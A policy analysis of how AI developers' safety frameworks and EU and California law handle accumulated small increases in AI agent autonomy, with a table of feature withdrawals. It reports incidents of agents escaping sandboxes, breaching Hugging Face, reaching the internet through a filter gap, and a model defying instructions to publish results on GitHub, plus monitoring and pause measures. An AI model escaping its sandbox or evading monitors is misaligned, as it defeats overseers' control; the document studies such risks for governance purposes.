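### Anthropic's rule for accumulated changes

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of a new or existing model. If the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment, it needed a comprehensive assessment too. Either of two conditions was enough:

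1. The model performed better on automated tests in risky domains by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute. Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same gain.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic included agent scaffolding among these methods.

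If each release improves performance by the equivalent of 1.3 times the compute, a reviewer who compares each release only with the one before it will see a 1.3-fold gain every time. Measured against the last fully assessed model, the gain is about 3.7-fold (1.3^5) at the fifth release and about 4.8-fold (1.3^6) at the sixth, so the sixth passes the fourfold threshold and triggers a comprehensive assessment.

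The newly assessed model then becomes the reference. This could allow gradual drift if the assessment only looked at differences from the reference, but the comprehensive assessment tested the model against fixed capability thresholds. Small steps counted toward the trigger for a new assessment, and Anthropic had to act when a model reached a threshold. If a model came just below one, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft guidance shrinks the permitted step near a limit for the same reason.

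Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and scaffolding. A calendar rule is crude, since six months count the same however much work was done in them. But a team cannot avoid it by splitting a large change into small ones or arguing that each is minor.

The interval was originally three months. Anthropic extended it in October 2024, explaining that the shorter cycle had made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that its latest evaluations finished three days late, and said the delay improved their quality. Frequent cumulative reviews can evidently leave too little time for careful testing, even at a company with a large safety staff.

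The rule was designed to count gains in capability, so it would have detected growing autonomy only by accident. The comprehensive assessment focused on mass-casualty weapons and the automation of AI research. An agent with many new permissions could pass both parts and still be dangerous in other ways.

### From a trigger to periodic reports

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models together, along with internal models that pose significant additional risks. It describes the models' capabilities, how they could cause a catastrophe and the safeguards in place, then assesses the remaining risk.

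Version 3.4 keeps this arrangement. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Adding a feature to an existing model is not one of these triggers.

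The periodic report can still cover accumulated changes. Anthropic must discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report and what they mean for the overall risk. If it weakened a safeguard in five small steps between April and August, it should treat them as one change in the September report. The baseline for this comparison moves forward with each report, so a slow decline over several reports would have to show up in the assessment of absolute risk instead. That assessment depends on judgement, and it might never include a change too small to be "noteworthy" in any one period.

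Changes can also take a long time to appear in a report. Since July 2026, a report has been allowed to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a change that Anthropic made the day after one report's cut-off date might not appear in a published report for about seven months. By comparison, auto mode took five months to go from preview to default on Claude Code's Team plan.

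Version 3.4 goes further than its predecessor in one respect, because the thresholds in its recommendations for the industry concern "capability or usage". One of them applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. An unchanged model could cross this threshold if a company gave it more access. Risk Reports must also cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Both provisions depend on how much autonomy a system has been given as well as what the model can do. The threshold is very high, however, because it concerns sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems used inside major AI companies.

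The consequences of a bad result have changed too. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to restrict a model's deployment if the model crossed a threshold and Anthropic could not put the required safeguards or an equivalent in place. Under version 3.4, Anthropic explains in the Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks. It commits to delay only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, although it says it might pause in others. Its reason is that total risk depends on every developer, and that if only careful companies stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

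The newer policy therefore makes the review wider but its limit less definite. This is a change for the worse for anyone worried about small steps, because reviewers who find that total risk has risen no longer have a fixed point at which they must stop. Some checks remain. Anthropic says it will acknowledge high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on a comparison with competitors, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review.

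### OpenAI's revision

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document's risk tiers cover harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. This is a wider range than in the Preparedness Framework, from which OpenAI had removed persuasion in 2025.

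A larger change began after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect the environments where models operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds when it designated Astra its first Critical model, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

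OpenAI had by then changed some of its practices. Its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools, but in August it began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The rule now took into account a model's access to tools as well as its capabilities.

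If the new system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Some evidence suggests that this would have helped in July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the system with that incident in mind, so this success is weaker evidence than success on a new case would be. In September, the system flagged a real breach within 15 minutes, when a model in training reached the live internet.

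Monitoring and cumulative review catch different problems. A monitor flags suspicious behaviour, so it would not flag an agent that gains four permissions and uses them as intended. The danger of combining those permissions may become visible only when something goes wrong. To cover growing autonomy, the revised framework will also need a rule for when an agent's permissions themselves require a new assessment.

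### Tools and integrations in the EU Code

The EU Code comes closest to listing small increases in autonomy as a reason to review again. A developer that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the model's severe risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples of what could do so include access to additional tools, more computing power while the model runs, and material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Serious incidents and near misses can also count.

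If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the change to customers. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have stayed the same. An agent that had gained an email tool in the meantime would not easily qualify for this exception.

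As with OpenAI's framework, the test is whether an earlier explanation still holds, so the baseline remains the last report. The word "materially" is the weak point, because the Code does not explicitly tell developers to combine individually immaterial changes. The six-monthly update gives them an occasion to do so, but outsiders would struggle to check whether they did, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the public may see only summaries.

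### Applying the texts to two products

In the first case, suppose the company that sells the office assistant also developed the underlying model, fully assessed it when version 1 of the assistant came out, and then released a new version every two months without changing the model. The second case is Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. Only version 3.4 and the EU Code applied to Anthropic at that time, so the other entries in the last column are hypothetical.

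| | Versions 2 to 5 of the office assistant | Auto mode as the default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Left to judgement | Left to judgement |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Required after six months, when version 4 appears | Not required by the change itself |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No separate review, but the next periodic report covers the model | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Probably not required | Probably not required |
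| EU Code of Practice | Left to judgement, with an update after six months for a top model | Left to judgement |

Anthropic's old rule is the only one that definitely requires a review of the assistant between scheduled reports, but a trigger achieves little if the review assesses the wrong risks. When version 4 appears, six months of improvements have accumulated, so the company tests whether the model could help build a weapon or automate AI research. The model passes because being able to send email doesn't make it better at either task. The test takes about a month, so it ends before version 5 removes the permission prompt, and nobody has examined whether a fraudster could redirect a payment.

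OpenAI's framework would probably not cover the fraud either. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group could reasonably decide that a payment tool in an office assistant does not risk harm near that scale. It might decide differently about a model with High cyber capability if the earlier report had relied on a person approving each action.

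If Anthropic treated customers' approval of Claude Code's commands as a safeguard against catastrophe in its previous Risk Report, it should discuss the new default in its next one. Otherwise, the policy allows the company to treat the change as an ordinary product decision. Under the EU Code, Anthropic would also have had to judge whether the new default materially changed how people used the model.

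Anthropic did examine auto mode. It published the tester study, the analysis of flagged sessions and two sets of outside tests with its August announcement. This is considerably more than its policy requires for a new default setting, and the company may also have carried out security reviews that it did not publish. But the framework did not require this evidence, so it did not specify what Anthropic should compare auto mode with or what result would have been bad enough to stop the change.

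### Why developers concentrate on models

OpenAI argues that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and that a high bar keeps attention on those risks. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to focus on catastrophe and handles other harms through its usage policy and separate research. Companies also have security teams that review new features. If every new email tool required an assessment of catastrophic risk, the experts who do these assessments would have less time for the models that might warrant one. Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval suggests this is a practical problem.

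A more technical argument is that a good test of the model already covers many later changes to the product. OpenAI tests models at their most capable settings, with the best available scaffolding and almost no refusals. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for testing models without safety training and took into account the scaffolding a realistic attacker could use. If a model cannot help build a weapon under these conditions, adding memory to an office assistant is unlikely to change the result. For dangerous knowledge and skills, this is a convincing reason not to repeat the whole assessment for every new feature.

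This argument is less convincing for harm that an agent causes by itself. A test of the model's maximum ability shows what the agent could do, but not how often it will do it in a particular product or whether anyone will be there to stop it. In OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident, the scaffolding from its public products made attacks far less likely, which suggests that the software around the model greatly affects some severe risks.

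Scaffolding also improves after a model is tested. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model may later do, and says it will reassess its evaluations as needed. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without major new training. Both points favour a rule that counts accumulated changes, like the one Anthropic used to have.

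Another weakness of the argument from separate security reviews is that those reviews approved the office assistant's four increments. The framework's assessment is broad but covers only catastrophic risks. The security team considers ordinary harms such as payment fraud, but usually only those that the latest change could cause. Both processes can therefore miss a fraud that depends on four separate releases.

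## Laws that require a new assessment after a substantial modification

Developers cannot change a law the way they can change their own safety frameworks, as Anthropic has done and OpenAI plans to do. Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system requires a new assessment. The Act covers whole systems as well as the models inside them, so a new tool or permission can count as a modification even if the model stays the same. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so there are no enforcement decisions to examine, and the evidence is limited to the Act's wording and how lawyers and researchers interpret it.

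### How the AI Act's mechanism works

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one, as with some medical devices. It can also be high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, credit and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of software that sorts CVs for recruitment.

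For these systems, the Act works as follows:

1. Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, to show whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Providers of recruitment software do this themselves, without an outside body.
2. After the system is on the market, anyone who changes it has to decide whether the change is a substantial modification. Article 3(23), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets two conditions. The change must be one "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". It must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or modify "the intended purpose for which the AI system has been assessed".
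3. If the change meets both conditions, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, and the Act treats the modified system as a new one.
4. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count. A provider could, for example, plan to retrain a CV-sorting tool every month and set limits on how far its accuracy may differ between men and women.
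5. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, has three criteria for treating a modified product as new, set out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026). The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, the nature of the hazard must have changed or the level of risk increased, and someone must make the product available or put it into service. Under the Blue Guide, software updates count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and the manufacturer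 can keep old tests and documents for anything the modification did not affect.

### Whether the law counts the sum

The definition refers to "a change" and does not mention a series of changes. But it compares the change with the initial conformity assessment, which stays the same until there is a new one. The Blue Guide likewise refers to a product's "original" performance. Reviewers therefore have a fixed reference version, but no instruction to add up the changes made since then.

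The difference matters in practice. Suppose a provider's first assessment finds that its CV-sorting tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants, and the provider declares that the rate will stay below 5%. Each later update adds 0.3 percentage points. There are at least three ways to apply the definition:

- If the provider looks only at what each update adds, 0.3 points may never seem enough to affect compliance, and no update leads to a new assessment.
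- If it checks the whole system against the declared limit after each update, the seventh takes the rate to 5.1% and triggers a new assessment.
- If it compares the current rate with the original 3% and treats a rise of more than one point as significant, the fourth update triggers a new assessment, at 4.2%.

The wording fits the second and third readings better than the first, because compliance depends on the whole system. An update can break a requirement even if it is no larger than earlier updates. However, many of the Act's requirements are less definite than a 5% limit. Accuracy has to be "appropriate" and the remaining risk acceptable, so a provider assessing its own product can easily decide that a slightly worse system still qualifies.

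Providers must also manage a system's risks throughout its life and monitor it after sale, whether or not anyone modifies it. A careful provider could notice accumulated changes this way, but these duties do not set a point at which the provider must repeat the conformity assessment.

The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). A notice reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among those the Commission was preparing. Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, though the Commission had by then published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

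Schnurr proposes that the guidelines distinguish between changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation, including human oversight. This would help with AI agents, since new tools change the system and auto-approval changes human oversight. He also cites adding external tools and increasing autonomy as an example of a change that could affect compliance.

Schnurr suggests a "backstop" of periodically reassessing whether several updates, each too small to be a substantial modification, add up to one. He offers this as an option for the AI Office to consider, and says its benefits should be weighed against the extra work. The proposal implies that the present rules do not clearly require such a check. His paper is part of a project that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which may help explain his concern that a broad definition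 would discourage companies from improving their products. It is hard to attribute the backstop to the same influence, because it would give these companies more work.

As with aircraft, requiring a new assessment for every change could delay safety improvements. Periodic checks would avoid this delay because the provider could keep releasing small updates between them.

### Chained systems

Even a provider that adds up all its own changes may miss those made by others. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk from surgery. System B uses this estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C watches patients after surgery and raises an alarm sooner for those System A rated high-risk. System D allocates beds, partly based on System C's alarms.

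The provider of System A then recalibrates it on newer patient data, under a plan the provider had declared in advance. Its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate, and the update does not count as a substantial modification. But System C was tested with the old estimates. If the update moves some patients into a lower risk class, System C will wait longer before raising an alarm about them. System C may therefore perform worse even though its own provider has not changed it.

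The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, issued on 19 May 2026, address part of this problem. They are not binding, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI* (2026) predicts that the authorities will use them as a benchmark. Under the draft, several AI systems that together influence a decision about a person count as one system, so that a provider can't escape the rules by splitting a product into parts. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, this extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The Commission has not yet applied the same idea to a product split into successive releases.

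A full list of changes may also be hard to assemble. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The original provider has to cooperate with the new provider and share necessary information, unless it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

### How broadly to define the first assessment

Because planned changes do not count as substantial modifications, a provider benefits from planning for many of them. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice. A company that has its hiring tool assessed only for entry-level shop jobs may need a new assessment when a customer uses it to hire managers. If the first assessment covers every kind of job, that use is already planned.

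Exempting planned changes could improve safety, because a provider that lists memory, background execution, wider tools and auto-approval in its first assessment has to think about all four before customers depend on any of them. But unlike the FDA's guidance on change plans for medical devices, Article 3(23) does not mention the collective impact of planned changes. The exemption depends only on whether the provider foresaw or planned the change in that assessment. If a vague sentence about "additional automation" were enough, the exemption would cover almost any change. Authorities could prevent this by accepting a change as planned only if the provider had described it specifically and tested it together with the other planned changes.

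A broad assessment also costs more at the start, because the provider needs evidence for uses that may never happen. Small companies may prefer a narrow one and accept that they may have to repeat it.

### General-purpose assistants

Many AI agents begin as general assistants with no high-risk purpose, so their providers never carry out a conformity assessment that a later version could be compared with. Schnurr considers a provider that adds planning and the use of outside tools to such an assistant. The assistant can now act much more independently and, during a larger task, may do something that would be high-risk if a specialised product did it. Article 25 transfers duties to a company that changes a system's purpose, but in this case nobody has decided on a new purpose.

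The change can also come from users. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. HR staff rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates. It is unclear at what point this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers, which would hardly be proportionate.

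The draft guidelines make the assistant's developer partly responsible by telling providers of general-purpose systems to describe all the intended uses. According to another commentary, Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a disclaimer or a narrow description does not keep a product out of the high-risk class if customers are realistically going to use it for a high-risk purpose. This would make it harder to sell an assistant to HR departments while calling it an office tool. But an increase in autonomy would not by itself require an assessment, because the classification depends on what the system is for. The draft also says that a system can be high-risk even if a person is involved, so an agent that asks for approval before every action and one that never asks belong to the same class if they have the same purpose.

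### Agents that change without a release

An agent with memory can change its behaviour over time even if its developer releases no updates. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this runtime behavioural drift. They note that the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after deployment, which they take to include accumulated memory and adjustment to feedback. It is difficult to say when expected adaptation becomes a substantial modification.

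They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced does not currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This is stricter than testing each update case by case, because a provider that cannot tell how its agent has changed cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements, whether or not a substantial modification has occurred. An agent could still comply if its provider keeps records of its memory and actions and checks them against limits set in advance.

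In their view, the provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Turning on auto-approval for an assistant would barely change this inventory, because the assistant can take the same actions as before. To be useful in a cumulative review, the inventory would also have to record who approves each action.

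Nannini and colleagues' conclusion is a legal interpretation that no court or regulator has confirmed. They relied partly on working drafts of the technical standards that will spell out the Act's requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published by then. Nannini and colleagues also found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

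### Systems sold before the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The late standards were one reason for the delay.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date get a further exemption. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they fall within the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date, and this is judged by type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless. For other customers, the exemption has no end date, so a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design does not change significantly.

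This gives a provider an incentive to add autonomy before the deadline, since features that are part of the design on 1 December 2027 are not later changes. After the deadline, the provider has an incentive to keep each change small enough to avoid being called significant. If a change counts as substantial, a provider with an assessed system has relatively little extra work, because it can reuse much of its earlier assessment. A provider with an exempt system would have to meet all the high-risk requirements for the first time.

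Whether an exempt system could keep its exemption through a series of small changes depends again on which earlier version authorities compare it with. According to a recital in the Act, a significant change in design means essentially the same as a substantial modification. But an exempt system has no initial conformity assessment, so an authority would need another reference version. The natural choice is the design on the application date. An authority that compared the current product with that version would detect the combined effect of small changes, if someone had kept a record of the old design. The Commission could settle the question by specifying this reference version in its guidelines.

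The exemption may matter less for AI agents than for products that change more slowly. Customers may insist on a system that meets the new rules, and a company that refuses to make large changes for years will probably lose business to its competitors. The exemption could still delay a new assessment through dozens of releases.

### Other laws with a modification trigger

The AI Act has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat such a company as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* notes that this threshold is only indicative, and that the underlying test is whether the change could lead to "substantially modified generality, capabilities or systemic risk". It adds that some modifications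 greatly change a model's behaviour without using much compute. A company could add memory, scheduling, tools and auto-approval without any training, so none of them would count towards the threshold.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, comes closer to covering small increases in autonomy. Its definition of a substantial modification, in Article 3(30), has the same structure as the AI Act's. A change counts if it affects compliance with the essential requirements or modifies the purpose for which the product was assessed. Schnurr reports that, under draft Commission guidance, it matters whether a software update gives attackers a new way in, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or severity of a known risk. Letting an assistant send email would probably make a new kind of attack possible, since an outsider could then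 try to make it send private data. Auto-approval would change the likelihood that such an attack succeeds. These factors apply whether or not the product has a high-risk purpose, but they concern only cybersecurity, and the draft applies them to "an update", in the singular.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report, so each sets its own threshold. A new default setting in an agent would not normally require a report, because it does not modify the model.

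SB 53 counts cumulative changes in one place, its definition of a frontier model. A model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modifications by the developer. A company therefore cannot stay below the limit by dividing its training into stages. The legislature could write this rule because computing operations are easy to add up, while permissions have no comparable unit.

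| Rule | What sets it off | Compared with | Would the assistant's four increments count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Initial conformity assessment | Only if the assistant is high-risk |
| EU guidelines on modified models | More than a third of the original training compute, as an indication | Original model | Very unlikely |
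| Cyber Resilience Act | Change that affects security compliance or purpose | Assessed product | Wider tools probably, auto-approval possibly |
| California SB 53 | Substantially modified frontier model | Existing model, by the developer's own criteria | Very unlikely |

### The office assistant as an office tool and in recruitment

The assistant is sold as a tool for email, calendars and payments, so it is not high-risk under the AI Act. It has no conformity assessment, and none of the four releases requires one. Nannini and colleagues treat finance agents that process invoices and trigger payments as high-risk only if the agents assess creditworthiness. This part of the Act therefore does not cover the payment fraud that became possible with version 5, although data protection and cybersecurity law may still apply.

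Suppose the same company sells the assistant for recruitment after December 2027. Version 1 reads applications, proposes a ranking and drafts replies, and a recruiter approves everything. This version needs a conformity assessment. The table covers the case where the company did not plan for the later features in that assessment.

| Release | What it does in recruitment | Substantial modification? |
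|---|---|---|
| Version 2, memory | Stores notes on what the recruiter prefers | Arguable, since the notes may change how it ranks applicants |
| Version 3, background execution | Ranks applications overnight | Probably not, if the recruiter still approves the result |
| Version 4, wider tools | Sends rejections and books interviews | Likely, because it now acts on the ranking |
| Version 5, auto-approval | Rejects applicants without asking | Very likely, because it weakens human oversight |

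The Act works much better here than in the office example. It requires human oversight, so the company cannot remove the recruiter's approval and call this a convenience feature. For the same reason, the release that caused most concern in the original example is the one most likely to lead to a new assessment. The company could avoid a new assessment by describing auto-approval in the first one, but it would then have to show at that stage that the assistant met the requirements without a recruiter's approval.

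The new assessment may still be incomplete. If the company follows the Blue Guide, it need not repeat tests on parts that version 5 did not affect, and it may count the memory feature among them because that feature has not changed since version 2. Suppose a recruiter once rejected several applicants with gaps in their employment, and the assistant stored this as a preference. While the recruiter read every rejection, someone could notice that the assistant was turning away people who had taken time off to care for children. Version 5 would reject them overnight, without the recruiter reading each rejection, and a reviewer would find the problem only by treating memory as affected by auto-approval. The angle-of-attack sensors on Boeing's 737 MAX were left out of review for a similar reason, because the sensors themselves had not changed.

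## Cases of withdrawal: why autonomy is seldom taken back once users depend on it

A risk that reviewers missed does less damage if the company withdraws the feature soon after problems appear. Companies sometimes do this, occasionally on the same day, so the claim that they seldom withdraw autonomy needs checking against actual cases.

In a full withdrawal, a company removes a feature and does not bring it back, as the maker of the office assistant would do if it deleted the payment tool. A company can also narrow a feature by adding limits or checks, or by offering it to fewer people. For example, the maker could narrow auto-approval by bringing back the permission prompt only for payments to new bank details.

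### Ten cases

GPT-4o is a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Recall saves images of a user's screen so the user can search them later. Both cases show how companies respond when users object, though neither is mainly about autonomy.

| What the company took back | Time in use | People affected | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | About four days | ChatGPT users | Complaints about flattery | OpenAI restored the previous version |
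| GPT-4o itself, August 2025 | 15 months | ChatGPT users | The launch of GPT-5 | Paying users got it back within days, and OpenAI retired it in February 2026 |
| Recall, June 2024 | Not yet released | Buyers of new Windows PCs | Criticism from security researchers | Microsoft released it in April 2025 as opt-in |
| Tesla's rolling stops, February 2022 | About 15 months | Owners of about 54,000 cars | The US road safety regulator | Tesla disabled the feature |
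| Unrestricted use of Tesla's Autosteer, December 2023 | About eight years | Owners of about 2 million cars | The same regulator | The feature stayed, with more warnings and checks |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026 | Not published | OpenAI staff | The model got around restrictions | Limited access returned, with monitoring |
| The prototype in the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Not published | OpenAI researchers | The attack | OpenAI deactivated it |
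| Frontier training and tool use, September 2026 | Continuing work | OpenAI researchers | An agent reached the internet | Work resumed after 11 days, without live internet |
| Live internet in internal evaluations, October 2026 | Not published | Anthropic researchers | Claude misused real websites | Restrictions stay until Anthropic judges its safeguards reliable |
| Auto mode as the default for some unattended Claude Code runs, October 2026 | 17 days | Users of certain setups | Anthropic gave no reason | Users have to opt in |

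Six of the ten cases ended in narrowing. Three were full withdrawals: the GPT-4o update, the rolling stops and the prototype. In the tenth, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, brought it back and later retired it. Rolling stops are the only autonomy feature that was fully withdrawn after customers had used it for more than a few days, and a regulator forced that withdrawal.

This fits the hypothesis, but ten cases chosen because they made news or appeared in a detailed changelog cannot show how often autonomy is withdrawn. Nobody keeps a register of AI releases and reversals. Anthropic's October change is visible only because the company documents Claude Code in detail, and other developers may have made similar changes without announcing them. Many features also stay because they work well, and outsiders cannot distinguish these from features that stay because customers can no longer do without them.

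The cases inside AI companies differ from the products in other ways besides the number of people who relied on them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in its July incidents were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Companies may have acted faster in these cases because the danger was greater. A fairer test would list every autonomy feature that several developers released in one year, then check a year later which ones they had kept, narrowed or removed, and how many people were using each.

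### Withdrawals inside AI companies

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing records of its cyber evaluations, found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all of these evaluations the same day. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* described the stop on internal cyber evaluations as brief. Anthropic also paused some training and moved teams to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its earlier role.

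OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face attack, pausing its most capable models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then considered the other kinds of work one by one. Many of these were still on hold four weeks after the company discovered its agents' role. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the prototype that took part in the attack and barred researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026).

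The long-horizon model, by contrast, returned to use after a pause. Before the pause, OpenAI had told it in one test to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, and pausing the model stopped further incidents. But other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries used it.

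The September pause began after an agent in training used a gap in a filter to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed this could not happen, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. When OpenAI resumed on 1 October, the models still had browsers and coding tools, but could use them only on stored web pages and simulated sites.

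Even this withdrawal was slower than OpenAI intended. A staff member acknowledged the monitor's alarm after about three minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and people were unsure whether to end the run. The Israeli news report *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* (ynet) says that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alarm. OpenAI will not resume training that model.

These pauses delayed research, and OpenAI had to pay for the new monitoring. In August its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A security engineer at OpenAI explained in September that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need access to many tools and resources. The company still cut off the live internet.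 Dependence therefore does not always prevent withdrawal, at least after a serious and public incident.

Customers mostly kept what they already had. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause. The October restriction applied to training, not to users' own browsing. Astra's release was delayed by some weeks, but customers had not yet built anything on it.

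### Withdrawals from products in use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began restoring the previous version about three days later. Hardly anyone could have come to rely on the update by then, and the old version was ready to use.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some because they had built work around the model and others because they were attached to its manner. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that suddenly removing models people depended on in their workflows was a mistake. When the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. The 2025 restoration is the best evidence in the table that dependence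 can reverse a withdrawal. However, these users were losing a model they liked, and people might give up an automatic approval setting more easily.

Microsoft changed Recall before anyone depended on it. It announced the feature in May 2024 and planned to turn it on by default. Security researchers then showed that other software could easily read the saved data. In June Microsoft made Recall opt-in and postponed it, and the general release followed ten months later with stronger protection. Critics who find a problem before launch have a considerable advantage, because the company has to change only its own plans.

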